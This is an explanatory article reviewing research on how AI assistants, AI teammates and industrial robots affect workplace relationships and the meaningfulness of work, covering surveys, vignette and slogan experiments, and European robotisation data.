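# AI at work, relationships between people, and the meaning of work

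## What relationships contribute to meaningful work

Meaningful work is work that the person doing it experiences as worthwhile and significant. Psychologists, and more recently economists, attribute that experience partly to relationships with colleagues, managers, and the customers or patients whom the work serves. Artificial intelligence is now part of many of these relationships. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) cites figures showing that 43% of US workers used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) for their jobs in early 2026. It took up only 5.2% of US working hours. Gallup, the polling company, estimated that 13% of US employees used it daily in February 2026.

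Suppose a newly hired accountant needs to know how to record a partial refund. A few years ago, the accountant would have asked whoever sat nearest. Now the accountant asks an AI assistant, a system that one worker consults or delegates tasks to, usually in private. The accountant gets an answer in seconds without interrupting anyone or revealing that they didn't know. People value this. In an Australian survey covered in Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*, 28% of employees said they used AI because they did not want to bother a colleague. In a global survey described in FM Magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 71% felt more self-sufficient thanks to regular AI use.

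The colleague at the next desk would also have explained the refund, perhaps more slowly or less well, but might have added that this client disputes its refunds every spring. The colleague would have learned what the newcomer was working on, and the two would have had a reason to speak again. The colleague would also have had the small satisfaction of being needed, which researchers call mattering. Displacement is the loss of such an exchange when a machine takes over its practical purpose.

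Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and found both gains and losses. One employee now asked far more questions and sent 80 to 90% of them to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. About half reported no change in how their team worked together. The participants were early adopters discussing their employer's product without anonymity, so their answers are better evidence that AI replaces some help from colleagues than of how common this is.

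### What counts as meaningful work

Any job means something to the person who does it. King's College London's *What is meaningful work and does it matter* gives the examples of a social life, a way to pay for a lavish one, and hours of boredom. "Meaningful work" is a narrower term that covers only positive meanings. *Autonomy, Competence, Relatedness, and Beneficence* (Martela and Riekki, 2018) defines it as how significant and intrinsically valuable people find their work.

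Meaningful work differs from job satisfaction, which is how much people like their job, including its hours and conditions. A nurse can find the shifts miserable and still think the work matters, and someone with a pleasant office and short hours can suspect that the work is pointless. *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It* (Nikolova and Cnossen, 2020) found a correlation of only 0.33 between meaningfulness and satisfaction with working conditions among European workers, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Work engagement concerns motivation, or how much energy people bring to the job. Well-being is the broadest of these terms, covering passing moods, overall satisfaction and a sense of purpose, and meaningful work belongs with purpose.

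In *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) treat meaningfulness as one of two ingredients of job satisfaction. The other is "decent work", meaning minimum conditions such as fair pay and job security. Separating meaningfulness from satisfaction is more useful for studying AI, because a tool could easily raise satisfaction and lower meaning by removing a tedious chore that also gave someone a reason to talk to a colleague.

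Researchers measure meaningfulness by asking people about it. One established questionnaire, the Work and Meaning Inventory, includes the statement "I have a good sense of what makes my job meaningful", which people rate from "absolutely untrue" to "absolutely true". Large national surveys rarely have room for a full questionnaire, so Nikolova and Cnossen used two statements, "you have the feeling of doing useful work" and one about the feeling of work well done, which people answered on a scale from "never" to "always". They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 100, on which the median worker scored about 90. Because most people score near the top, the index distinguishes poorly between them.

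Experiments that last a few minutes usually measure the meaning of a single task rather than a whole job. People can find a task pointless and still find their job worthwhile, so a change in the meaning of a task doesn't necessarily change how they feel about the job.

### Three needs, and being of use to others

Much of this research relies on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed to explain motivation. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs:

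- Autonomy is the sense of acting by choice. A typical survey item is "I feel my choices on my job express who I really am".
- Competence is the sense of being able to do the work well ("At work, I feel capable at what I do").
- Relatedness is the need to feel connected to and valued by other people. It runs in both directions: workers feel that colleagues care about them, and they care in return.

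When work meets these needs, people can see its point and do it for that reason; otherwise, they depend on pay or pressure to keep going.

Martela and Riekki added a fourth source, beneficence, the sense of doing good for others. One of their survey items was the feeling that "my actions at work have a positive impact on the people around me". They surveyed 594 employees in Finland, 342 people in India and 373 in the United States, and estimated how strongly each source was associated with meaningful work when the other three were held constant. The figures below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. A figure of 0.15 means that people one standard deviation higher on that source scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on meaningfulness.

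| Source of meaning | Finland | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Competence | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Relatedness | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Beneficence | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Relatedness has a modest link to meaningful work in all three countries, even after accounting for beneficence. The link was larger before that adjustment (0.21 in Finland, 0.22 in India and 0.13 in the United States). So the two overlap, and one plausible reason is that workers can be useful to their colleagues. Had the accountant's neighbour explained the refund, the neighbour would have had both company and a chance to help. However, the samples were not representative. The Finnish one came from two companies and a leadership course, and the other two came from an online marketplace for paid tasks.

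### How much relationships explain

Nikolova and Cnossen used far better samples, with 48,420 employees in 30 countries from the 2005, 2010 and 2015 European Working Conditions Surveys. They measured relatedness with two statements, one about help and support from colleagues and one about help and support from the manager. Workers who scored 10 points higher on relatedness (also out of 100) scored about 1.7 to 1.9 points higher on meaningfulness. The same difference in autonomy was associated with about 1.3 points more meaningfulness, and in competence with 0.4. Income had no detectable link with meaningfulness after controlling for the other factors.

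The study then used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor helps explain why some workers find their jobs more meaningful than others do. Because the factors overlap, each one's estimated contribution depends on the order in which they enter the model, so the method averages that contribution over every possible order. Autonomy, competence and relatedness together accounted for 60% of the explained variation, with relatedness contributing the most of the three. Income and benefits accounted for less than 0.5%, and adding career prospects, job insecurity and working hours raised the total to only about 13%.

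The three needs together account for roughly 12% of the variation in meaningfulness between workers. The abstract puts the figure at about 60% "of the variation", but that is their share of what the model explains, and the model explains only about a fifth of the differences between workers, leaving most of them unexplained. Relatedness, as the largest of the three needs, must account for between 4% and 12% of all the variation. Pay and benefits account for about 0.1% at most, so relatedness explains at least forty times as much.

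Brookings' *What makes a job meaningful?*, the pair's own summary for general readers, calls relationships the most important determinant of meaningfulness. That holds among the factors they could test, which did not include benefiting society because the European survey had no question about it. De Schouwer, Deneus and Forti (2025), in *What is Meaningful Work?*, found that benefiting society matters more than relationships. They compared the same workers over time, using a survey that followed more than 1,600 US workers between 2015 and 2018. A 10% rise in the sense of having a social impact went with a rise of about 4.4% in meaning, compared with 3.1% for the same rise in autonomy and 1.6% for relatedness. The estimate for competence was close to zero but too imprecise to conclude much from.

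Comparing people with themselves avoids a problem in the European data, where someone who answers every question cheerfully will report both kind colleagues and meaningful work. The link between relatedness and meaningful work remained in this comparison, but its strength varied among workers. De Schouwer and colleagues sorted their sample into three groups. In the largest, about half the workers, relatedness had the second-strongest link to meaningful work, after social impact. In another group, which made up 27% of the sample and was common in sales and transport, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

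Neither study shows whether help makes work meaningful because it solves a problem or because another person took the trouble to give it. This question matters most for AI, because practical help is the part of a relationship that an AI assistant can now supply. An assistant that solves problems faster should do no harm in the first case, but in the second it would remove what made the help meaningful. The statements in the 2015 European survey are about help and support, but they cannot separate the two explanations because nearly all help came from people at that time.

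### Which relationships, and which kind of AI

Peers, managers and customers contribute to meaningful work in different ways. Workers can both give help to peers and receive it from them. A manager who offers support also has power over tasks and pay, which is why a manager's recognition matters. Ghosh and colleagues list supportive coworkers, appreciation and competent leadership as separate sources of meaning identified in earlier research. Nikolova and Cnossen's index combines colleagues and managers, so it cannot show which of them matters more.

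These measures of relatedness hardly cover customers, patients and clients, who are counted under social impact as the people who benefit from the work. In some jobs they may be the main source of meaning. De Schouwer and colleagues found that workers in health support and social services report high social impact but comparatively little autonomy, competence and relatedness. A care worker in that position would probably lose more from software that takes over conversations with patients than from a chatbot that answers questions about the rota.

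AI enters these relationships in three main ways:

- **As an assistant**, it takes questions that used to go to peers and managers. The accountant's case is of this kind.
- **As a teammate**, it takes part in a group's shared conversation or work as if it were a member. The people still talk to each other, but in different company.
- **As a replacement for a human contact**, it stands where a person stood, as when a customer reaches a chatbot instead of a clerk. The clerk then loses contact with the people the work is for.

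Digital technology can also strengthen contact. IESE Insight's *How to preserve the meaning of work in the digital era* points out that telemedicine lets medical professionals relate to patients in ways that were not possible before. Such tools can also replace face-to-face meetings, however, so we can infer little about one use from evidence about another. For example, a team may get on well with an AI teammate while clerks in the same building miss dealing with customers.

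### Effect sizes and causes

Studies of AI at work use many different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standardised effects, which express a difference in standard deviations. For example, Nikolova and colleagues asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but a random half were told that an AI system had written them, and the rest were told that a human professional had. The AI label lowered the perceived meaning of the task by 0.07 standard deviations.

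That is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would rank at about the 47th percentile of the human group. On Martela and Riekki's Finnish scale, which runs from 1 to 7, this would be a shift of less than a tenth of a point. The AI label had a larger effect on behaviour than on feelings, making people about 13% less likely to offer a slogan of their own.

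Because the labels were assigned at random, the label must have caused the difference. Most surveys of AI use can't establish cause this way. Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of AI are lonelier than other workers. AI may have replaced their conversations, or people who were already isolated may turn to AI because they have nobody to ask. Remote work may also cause both the loneliness and the heavy use, since remote workers have no colleagues nearby and can reach a chatbot more easily. All three explanations would produce the same correlation, but taking the AI away would help only in the first case.

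Gensler, an architecture firm that designs offices, surveyed more than 16,400 office workers in 16 countries. According to Meadowlands Media's *Survey*, the heaviest AI users did not report less contact with other people. The article credits AI with boosting collaboration, but it is at least as likely that people in busy, collaborative jobs use more of everything, including AI.

Following the same workers over time rules out fixed differences in temperament, but not changes such as a move to remote work that increases both AI use and loneliness. A field experiment, which randomly assigns the AI tool to real workers in their usual setting, can rule those out too. Remote workers and lonely people should be about equally common among those with and without the tool, so a gap in loneliness that opens up afterwards is good evidence that the tool caused it.

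## Working with a person compared with working with a machine

When an AI system takes over from a colleague, several things change together. The accountant with a refund to record loses a conversation, does less of the working-out, and knows that the answer came from software. Any of these could make the work feel less meaningful. If people do find more meaning in working with each other, there are three possible explanations:

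- **The missing relationship.** A colleague can notice, appreciate and remember the person they work with. Someone who works with a machine goes without that.
- **Lost ownership.** The machine takes the part of the work that made the result feel like the worker's own. A human colleague who took the same part would do the same damage.
- **Beliefs about machines.** People think less of a piece of work when they learn that AI was involved, even if they have lost no company and no tasks.

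The remedy depends on the explanation. An employer can restore workers' sense of ownership by dividing the tasks differently while keeping the AI system, but that would not help a worker who misses the colleague. If the problem comes from beliefs about AI, it may fade as people get used to the technology.

### A human or an AI colleague

In 2022, Shadan Sadeghian and Marc Hassenzahl, who study how people interact with technology, compared human and machine work partners in a vignette experiment. In this kind of experiment, people judge described situations whose details the researchers vary at random. The 104 participants did knowledge work such as programming and science, according to *Prof. Dr. Shadan Sadeghian*, the University of Siegen's profile of her research.

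Nikolova and colleagues describe a study in which participants imagined organising a large company meeting with a partner, who was either a human colleague or an AI system. Some participants had the more meaningful half of the job, preparing the content, while others had the routine half, arranging the time and place. In both roles, people found working with the AI less motivating and less meaningful than working with a human. They were also more inclined to see the AI as a subordinate or a tool than as a teammate.

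The experiment paired both human and AI partners with both roles, so the gap can't simply reflect people with AI partners getting the duller half of the job. It could still come from the missing relationship or from beliefs about machines. A vignette experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because participants had no real partner and could only report how they expected to feel. They also presumably imagined a reasonable human colleague, who answered emails and did a fair share of the work.

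### Sharing the work with an AI system

*The Soul of Work* (2024), a second vignette experiment by Sadeghian, Hassenzahl and Alarith Uhde, kept the AI system and varied how people worked with it. The scenario was planning nurses' shifts in a hospital. In the supervisory arrangement, the person oversaw what the system produced. The advisory arrangement relied on recommendations, and in the interactive one the person and the system planned the shifts together as teammates. People rated the interactive arrangement the most meaningful. According to the University of Siegen, people with an AI teammate also felt more responsible for the results and more satisfied.

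A person who draws up a rota jointly with an AI "teammate" makes more of the decisions than one who checks a finished rota, so the higher scores may not reflect anything like a relationship with the AI. Nikolova and colleagues link the scores to this involvement, because people found the job more meaningful when they dealt with the AI directly, took part in decisions and remained accountable. The partner was a machine in every version, so the lack of a human partner cannot explain the differences. The design is well suited to testing ownership, but it can't show whether working with a human would have produced even higher scores.

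Three small vignette experiments by Zhang and Amos (2026), which Nikolova and colleagues also review, support the ownership explanation. American participants rated creative work as less meaningful when the worker prompted an AI system or corrected its output than when a human did all the work. Lower autonomy and fewer chances to use skills largely accounted for the difference.

In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues randomly assigned 217 people to one of two descriptions of an AI system's role. Seeing the AI as a teammate rather than a tool was associated with a stronger sense of team cohesion. But research on managers by Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, suggests that presenting AI agents as employees may make people worse at spotting errors and readier to offload accountability, as O'Donnell (2026) reports in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*.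 The researchers observed that people delegated to these "employees" without monitoring them as they would a human subordinate.

That appears to contradict the nurse-rota experiment, in which people with an AI teammate felt more responsible. The most likely reason is that the two studies tested different things. Sharing a plan gives a person decisions to make, but giving the software a job title does not. An employer who copies only the title could therefore reduce accountability without making the work more meaningful.

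### When the AI system speaks first

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, examined how a person's standing changes when an AI system joins a team meeting. Their 50 participants watched four short videos of a team lead talking with three team members and "TAI", a Bluetooth speaker in a decorated clay pot. The AI gave either good or poor advice, and either waited for the lead to ask or volunteered it. For example, when the lead wanted to collect holiday plans, the competent version suggested that everyone mark them in their digital calendars. The less competent one suggested emails, which the lead would have had to compile.

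Half of the participants were supervisors in real life and answered as if they were the lead. The other half reported to a supervisor and judged the lead as a team member would. Both groups filled in the Job Diagnostic Survey, an established questionnaire that yields a "motivating potential score". This score is the average of three ratings (the variety of skills a job uses, whether it involves seeing tasks through from start to finish, and its impact on others) multiplied by the ratings for autonomy and feedback. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, so the score ranges from 1 to 125. Because the ratings are multiplied, a job with little autonomy scores low even if its other ratings are high.

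| How the AI behaved | Motivating potential, lead's view | Motivating potential, members' view | AI seen as a superior (1–7), lead's view | AI seen as a teammate (1–7), lead's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, when asked | 46.0 | 48.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Poor advice, volunteered | 43.9 | 41.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Good advice, when asked | 50.2 | 40.8 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Good advice, volunteered | 21.5 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

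The score fell sharply when the AI was both competent and proactive. Proactivity also lowered direct ratings of meaningfulness, but only when the advice was good. Participants wrote that the lead had become "TAI's assistant" and that the meeting could have gone ahead without him.

Feelings of ownership also fell. From the lead's point of view, when a competent AI volunteered advice instead of waiting to be asked, the sense of control over one's own work fell from 5.5 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale, accountability from 5.7 to 4.5, and confidence in one's own abilities from 5.8 to 4.2. Confidence was lower still, at 3.9, when the AI volunteered bad advice.

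Ghosh and colleagues conclude that people generally experience more meaning when the AI is less knowledgeable or less proactive. The lead's scores support a narrower conclusion. Of the four versions, a competent AI that waited for a question produced the highest motivating potential, and the lead was most likely to see it as a teammate. So protecting the lead's sense of meaning doesn't require making the software worse, but it does require leaving the lead room to direct the work.

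The team members were less impressed by a lead who consulted a competent AI. One of them said the lead did not seem to have many ideas and so had to ask TAI. A manager could therefore feel well supported by an AI system while losing standing with the team, and recognition from colleagues is part of what makes work meaningful. This may vary by occupation. In Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 24 employees for their other study, IT and healthcare staff expected AI to damage their social image, while service staff expected it to raise their standing.

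In the scripts, the competent, proactive AI interrupted the lead and finished his thoughts for him, so participants may have been reacting to bad manners as much as to initiative. But manners can't fully explain the result, because the less competent AI also interrupted, and the lead kept most of his standing by correcting it. Interruptions seem to hurt the lead's standing most when the interrupter is right. A pushy human deputy might do as much harm, but none of the videos included one. The experiment therefore supports the ownership explanation but doesn't show that machines are worse partners than people. It also relies on 50 people's reactions to a few short videos.

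### Identical slogans with different authors

The slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of beliefs about machines. Participants rated three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. They had no partner and never met the slogans' author, whom the researchers described as either "a marketing professional" or "an Artificial Intelligence (AI)-powered marketing software". Only that description varied, so any difference between the two groups must have started with what participants believed about the author.

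The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They ran the experiment on nationally representative panels, with 1,511 people in the United States in February and March 2025 and 2,117 in the Netherlands that April. Participants rated how meaningful the task was on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the slogans. To measure voluntary effort, the researchers let participants offer a slogan of their own at the end, and about 26% did.

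| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the task's meaning (7-point scale) | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.09 |
| Share offering a slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 (not significant) | −4.4 | −3.4 |
| Trust in the author to write a creative slogan (5-point scale) | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |

The evidence for an effect on meaning is weaker than the headline figure of 0.07 standard deviations suggests. The effect was not statistically significant in either country alone, and the combined result depends on how it is calculated. Comparing each person's change in rating gives the headline figure, which is significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the later ratings, adjusted for the earlier ones, gives 0.05, which narrowly misses that level. The task itself lowered its perceived meaning more than the label did. Among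 Dutch participants who believed that a human had written the slogans, the rating fell by 0.47 points between the start and the end, several times the effect of the AI label.

The drop in effort came mainly from the Netherlands, although the gap between the two countries could easily be chance. An earlier experiment suggests the opposite effect. Abel and Johnson (2025), whose work Nikolova and colleagues review, gave 654 Americans the same short story, labelled as either human or ChatGPT. Those who saw the ChatGPT label later typed about 19% more words in a transcription task. However, only people who had agreed to work in exchange for the story's ending did that task, so the two results are hard to compare.

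Trust fell by 0.37 standard deviations, about five times as much as meaning did. Participants clearly noticed the label and thought less of an AI author, but this had little effect on how they felt about their own task. Beliefs about machines therefore seem to affect meaning, but only slightly, at least in a brief task with nothing at stake. Only about half of the participants had a job, though there was no clear difference between those who did and those who didn't.

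The design does not show which belief was responsible. According to Nikolova and colleagues, people may have worried about losing jobs to AI, felt less ownership of the task or seen less room to express themselves. Their sense of ownership may therefore have fallen even though nobody lost any actual work. Some participants may also have liked the thought of helping a human professional they would never meet.

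The imagined AI colleague in Sadeghian and Hassenzahl's 2022 experiment appears to have lowered meaning by more than the slogan label did. These results don't show that the missing relationship caused the difference, because the experiments also differ in many other ways, including their tasks and samples, and small experiments often overstate effects.

### Whether a robot can be a good colleague

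The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids questioned whether working with a machine has to mean going without a relationship. *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?* (2020) starts from the common view that good colleagues help to make work meaningful. Nyholm and Smids argue that being a good colleague is largely a matter of behaviour, such as treating others with respect, supporting them and working constructively towards shared goals, and that a robot could do much of this. If so, a robot could be a good colleague in many respects and add to the meaning of someone's work.

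The argument relies on a contrast between colleagues and friends or romantic partners. Most people would feel cheated to learn that a friend of ten years had never felt anything for them, however kindly the friend had behaved. They expect less of colleagues, and can work happily for years beside someone whose private feelings they never learn, provided that person is pleasant and reliable. A robot therefore has a much better chance of being a good colleague than a good friend.

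The strongest objection is that good behaviour is not enough, even if robots are capable of it. Relatedness depends partly on being valued, and a machine that produces thanks on cue does not value anyone. A colleague's praise is worth having partly because the colleague noticed the work and could have kept quiet. Sadeghian raises a similar doubt in the University of Siegen profile, asking what pride in a joint result would mean if the AI can't be proud.

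The objection is stronger still for the help that people give. The accountant's neighbour would have helped someone who was stuck. Correcting an AI teammate's mistake may improve the work, but it does the teammate no good if, as is usually assumed, the system has no welfare of its own. Doing good for others was the strongest of the four sources of meaning in Martela and Riekki's Finnish sample. Nyholm and Smids could reply that many working relationships are too thin for this to matter much. They would be right about a supplier whom someone emails twice a year, but the reply is less convincing for the people someone sees every day.

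Some research suggests that people feel the difference. Ossadnik and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, found that workers value support from human coworkers more than support from AI. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) reports that robot coworkers weaken people's identification with their work team. Both results fit the missing-relationship explanation, but they also fit a general prejudice against machines.

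A study lasting several months could help to separate the effect of beliefs about machines from the effect of lacking a relationship with a human partner. A label can affect people as soon as they read it, whereas a working relationship develops as partners return favours and remember things. Researchers could randomly assign real workers a human or an AI partner, with the same division of tasks. A gap in meaningfulness on the first day would point to beliefs about machines, while a gap that widened as the human pairs got to know each other would point to the missing relationship. Experiments built on vignettes and slogans are too short to show this widening.

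Smids and Nyholm themselves raised a more practical worry in a paper with Hannah Berkers. Robots can take over repetitive tasks and leave people with more interesting ones, but they can also reduce the number of people in the workplace, which means fewer conversations and more isolation. This problem would remain even if every robot were an excellent colleague. Replacing one person in a team of eight with a robot changes little, but replacing seven leaves the remaining worker with no human teammates.

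### Why some people prefer the machine

Human colleagues can also be impatient, competitive or unkind, and some people would rather avoid them. The Australian employees who turned to AI were avoiding the slight awkwardness of bothering a colleague. Working with AI can also be pleasant. Professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble reported more positive emotions when they used it. In other experiments, however, people's motivation fell once they went back to working without AI.

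Dennis, Lakhiwal and Sachdeva (2023), in *AI Agents as Team Members*, used a laboratory experiment to test whether machines are easier to get along with than people. They varied whether one member of a virtual team was a human or an AI agent, and how well that member and the others performed. Participants rated the AI higher than a human on ability and integrity but lower on benevolence, and were about equally willing to work with either. When the AI performed well, they perceived less conflict than with a human who performed just as well. But they were less satisfied with how the team worked together when it included an AI.

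An experiment with a poker scenario found a clearer preference for machines. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article from the German research institute HIIG, describes how 797 people imagined that they had just finished a tournament and had done as well as their opponent or worse. The opponent was either a human or an AI system. Participants then rated how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task. Overall, they were more willing to work with the AI than with the human.

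This does not contradict Sadeghian and Hassenzahl's finding, because someone may sensibly choose a partner who is quick and never in a bad mood, and still find the work less meaningful. The poker experiment did not collect people's reasons, so it cannot show that freedom from judgement attracted them.

The study casts doubt on how far working with a machine frees people from judgement, because they can still judge themselves against it. Participants' trust in the AI dropped sharply when they learned that it had beaten them. They doubted its goodwill and integrity, and even rated it as less competent. HIIG attributes this to social comparison, in which people who do worse feel envy or self-doubt and distance themselves from whoever outperformed them.

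## Which tasks AI takes and what is left for people

A job is made up of many tasks. An accountant who records refunds also chases late invoices, explains figures to clients and closes the books each month, and probably finds some of these tasks more worthwhile than others. AI rarely takes over every task in a job. It removes some, changes others and creates new ones, such as checking the software's output. Whether the job becomes more or less meaningful depends largely on how the person spends the day after these changes.

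In this example with illustrative numbers, a nurse works 40 hours a week and rates the meaning of each task from 0 to 10. The nurse gives 3 to keeping records, 8 to helping with diagnosis, 9 to time with patients and 2 to checking an AI system's output. Before AI arrives, the nurse spends 14 hours on records, 10 on diagnosis and 16 with patients. If the meaning of the week is the average rating weighted by hours, it is (14 × 3 + 10 × 8 + 16 × 9) ÷ 40, or about 6.7.

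| Illustrative week | Records (hours) | Diagnosis (hours) | Patients (hours) | Checking AI (hours) | Average meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 14 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 6.7 |
| AI keeps records, nurse sees patients | 4 | 10 | 26 | 0 | 8.2 |
| AI keeps records, nurse checks output | 4 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 6.4 |
| AI diagnoses, nurse checks output | 14 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 5.5 |

The same record-keeping software raises the average if the nurse spends the saved time with patients, and lowers it if the nurse spends that time checking. So knowing that AI has taken over a dull task isn't enough to predict the result.

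The average is a simplification, because tasks affect each other. The nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse while writing up notes, in which case handing that task to AI would also make the time with patients less valuable. People may also find little meaning in small leftover tasks that are no longer clearly connected to the final result.

The same technology can affect jobs in one workplace differently. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) describes research by Barrett and colleagues on a hospital pharmacy that introduced a drug-dispensing robot. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting. Their assistants had selected the medicines and known where everything belonged. Now they loaded the robot, which determined where each item went, and they lost both competence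 and autonomy. The technicians gained status because the robot often broke down and only they were allowed to fix it, even though some assistants knew how.

### The tasks that AI can do

Employers often hope that AI will take the chores and leave people the interesting work. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether the tasks AI could take over are chores. They asked 202 US workers to rate tasks they knew well from their own occupations, covering 171 tasks in all. The 33 survey questions covered topics such as freedom, creativity, relationships and whether the task was pointless bureaucracy. The researchers then compared the ratings with a patent-based index of AI exposure, which estimates how much of the work AI could perform or change.

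Because 171 tasks cover only a small part of the economy, the researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation. The main comparison used its ratings of 3,179 computer-based tasks with likely AI exposure and 2,349 without.

Seven of the 33 ratings differed between tasks with likely AI exposure and other tasks. The first group, which includes an art director's basic layouts and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. The other tasks, such as counselling students, scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person interaction, building relationships and social connection. The groups showed no comparable difference in how meaningful or worthwhile the tasks felt. AI therefore seems to threaten autonomy more than relatedness as a source of meaning.

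The tasks left for people would be disproportionately social, which seems good for relationships at work. But the study rated tasks by their content, so a bookkeeping task such as recording a refund would probably score low for building relationships, even if it used to prompt conversations.

Using a language model as a rater also calls for some caution. GPT-4o's ratings differed from a human's by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale, only slightly more than two humans differed from each other. However, the researchers counted a gap of 0.1 points between the groups of tasks as large enough to matter. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias, such as a tendency to overrate how enjoyable creative work is, would not.

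Ranjit and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater raised a measure of agreement among the workers' ratings from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but adding the model's ratings in shuffled order produced nearly three quarters of the same gain. In a more convincing check, they repeated the comparison with human ratings alone, and six of the seven differences held up. The exception was creativity, so the finding that AI is more likely to affect creative tasks depends on the language model's ratings, while the workers' own ratings also support the findings about freedom and relationships.

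### Returning to unaided work

Four experiments suggest that a task may not keep its meaning when AI takes over the tasks around it, although the nurse example assumes that it does. Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and colleagues published the experiments in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, and Braun (2025) describes them in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*. About 3,500 participants did typical office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both unaided.

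Participants who moved from AI-assisted to unaided work reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation (the desire to do a task for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom. The comparison group that never used ChatGPT matters because anyone might tire of a second writing task. *Gen AI Makes People More Productive*, the American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint of the researchers' own article for managers, reports that AI improved both the quality and efficiency of the work.

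The researchers attribute the loss of motivation to people feeling disconnected from the task because they were not fully in charge of what they produced. Another possible cause is contrast, where an email feels more tedious to write because software has just written the last one in seconds. Giving people more control over the AI-assisted task should help if the cause is disconnection, but if it is contrast, the unaided task will still feel worse. A nurse might then find diagnosis duller after handing the records over to AI.

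Motivation and boredom are not the same as meaning, and early reactions can fade. Noy and Zhang (2023), cited in the slogan paper by Nikolova and colleagues, found that access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the gain had disappeared after two weeks. The losses might disappear too, although someone who switches between working with and without AI every day would keep experiencing the contrast.

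Which part of a task people keep also matters. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of writing, found that several ways of dividing the work saved time, but that taking a passive role in the early creative steps could reduce satisfaction and quality. Stronger writers may suffer more from losing those steps. This is somewhat at odds with one recommendation from Liu and colleagues, that AI should outline a performance review for the manager to finish, because the outline is where the manager decides what to say about the employee. Ranjit and colleagues suggest the opposite order, in which workers write down two or three key ideas before the AI drafts anything, and this seems better for anyone who values working out the ideas more than typing them up.

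### Industrial robots in Europe

Factories have a longer history of machines taking over tasks. The published version of Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev's robot paper (2024) covers 14 industries in 20 European countries. It combines the European Working Conditions Surveys of 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on industrial robots, which mostly do routine manual work such as welding, painting and packing. Its analysis of how meaningful workers find their jobs uses a sample of 26,083 people. "Robotisation" here means the growth in robots per 10,000 workers over four years.

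A struggling factory might have both unhappy workers and a reason to automate, so a simple comparison would make the robots look responsible for the unhappiness. The researchers therefore predicted an industry's robot adoption at home from its adoption in other countries, and used only the predicted part to estimate the robots' effect. Low morale in Spanish car plants, for example, is unlikely to make carmakers elsewhere in Europe buy robots. This technique, called an instrumental variable, would still give a misleading estimate if some other change, such as new foreign competition, hit an industry everywhere and made its jobs worse at the same time.

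The table gives the estimated effect of doubling robotisation. The researchers scaled each measure to have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a fall of 1% equals 0.05 standard deviations.

| Measure | Simple comparison | Using adoption in other countries | The same, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningfulness | −0.5% | −0.9% | −0.045 |
| Autonomy | −0.4% | −1.0% | −0.050 |
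| Competence | −0.3% | −0.7% | −0.035 |
| Relatedness | −0.1% (not significant) | −0.3% | −0.015 |

These effects are small, but robot numbers have much more than doubled in some industries. In 2020, food and drink manufacturers had 74 robots per 10,000 workers, while carmakers had 629. Nikolova and colleagues calculate that meaningfulness in food and drink manufacturing would fall by 6.8% if the industry caught up with carmakers. That figure is probably too high. They multiplied the effect of a 1% increase by 750, but their model uses a scale much like a logarithm, on which each doubling has roughly the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes just over three doublings, which implies a fall of 2 to 3%, or 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations.

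The result for human contact is the weakest, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for events that affected each country in particular years. People who work alone also did not answer the survey's questions about support from colleagues and managers. If robots replaced all of someone's teammates, that person would drop out of the relatedness figures instead of lowering them. The study therefore can't rule out the isolation that Smids, Nyholm and Berkers worried about.

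The effect of robotisation on autonomy clearly depended on people's tasks. People who worked with computers, and so probably controlled or programmed the machines, lost no autonomy, while people with repetitive tasks lost more than average. That fits the pharmacy case. But meaningfulness fell by about the same amount whatever people's tasks or skills, which the task-bundle account does not predict. The survey's broad questions about tasks may have missed the changes that mattered. Or robots may make people feel replaceable even when their own tasks stay the same, much as the AI label made the slogan task feel slightly less meaningful.

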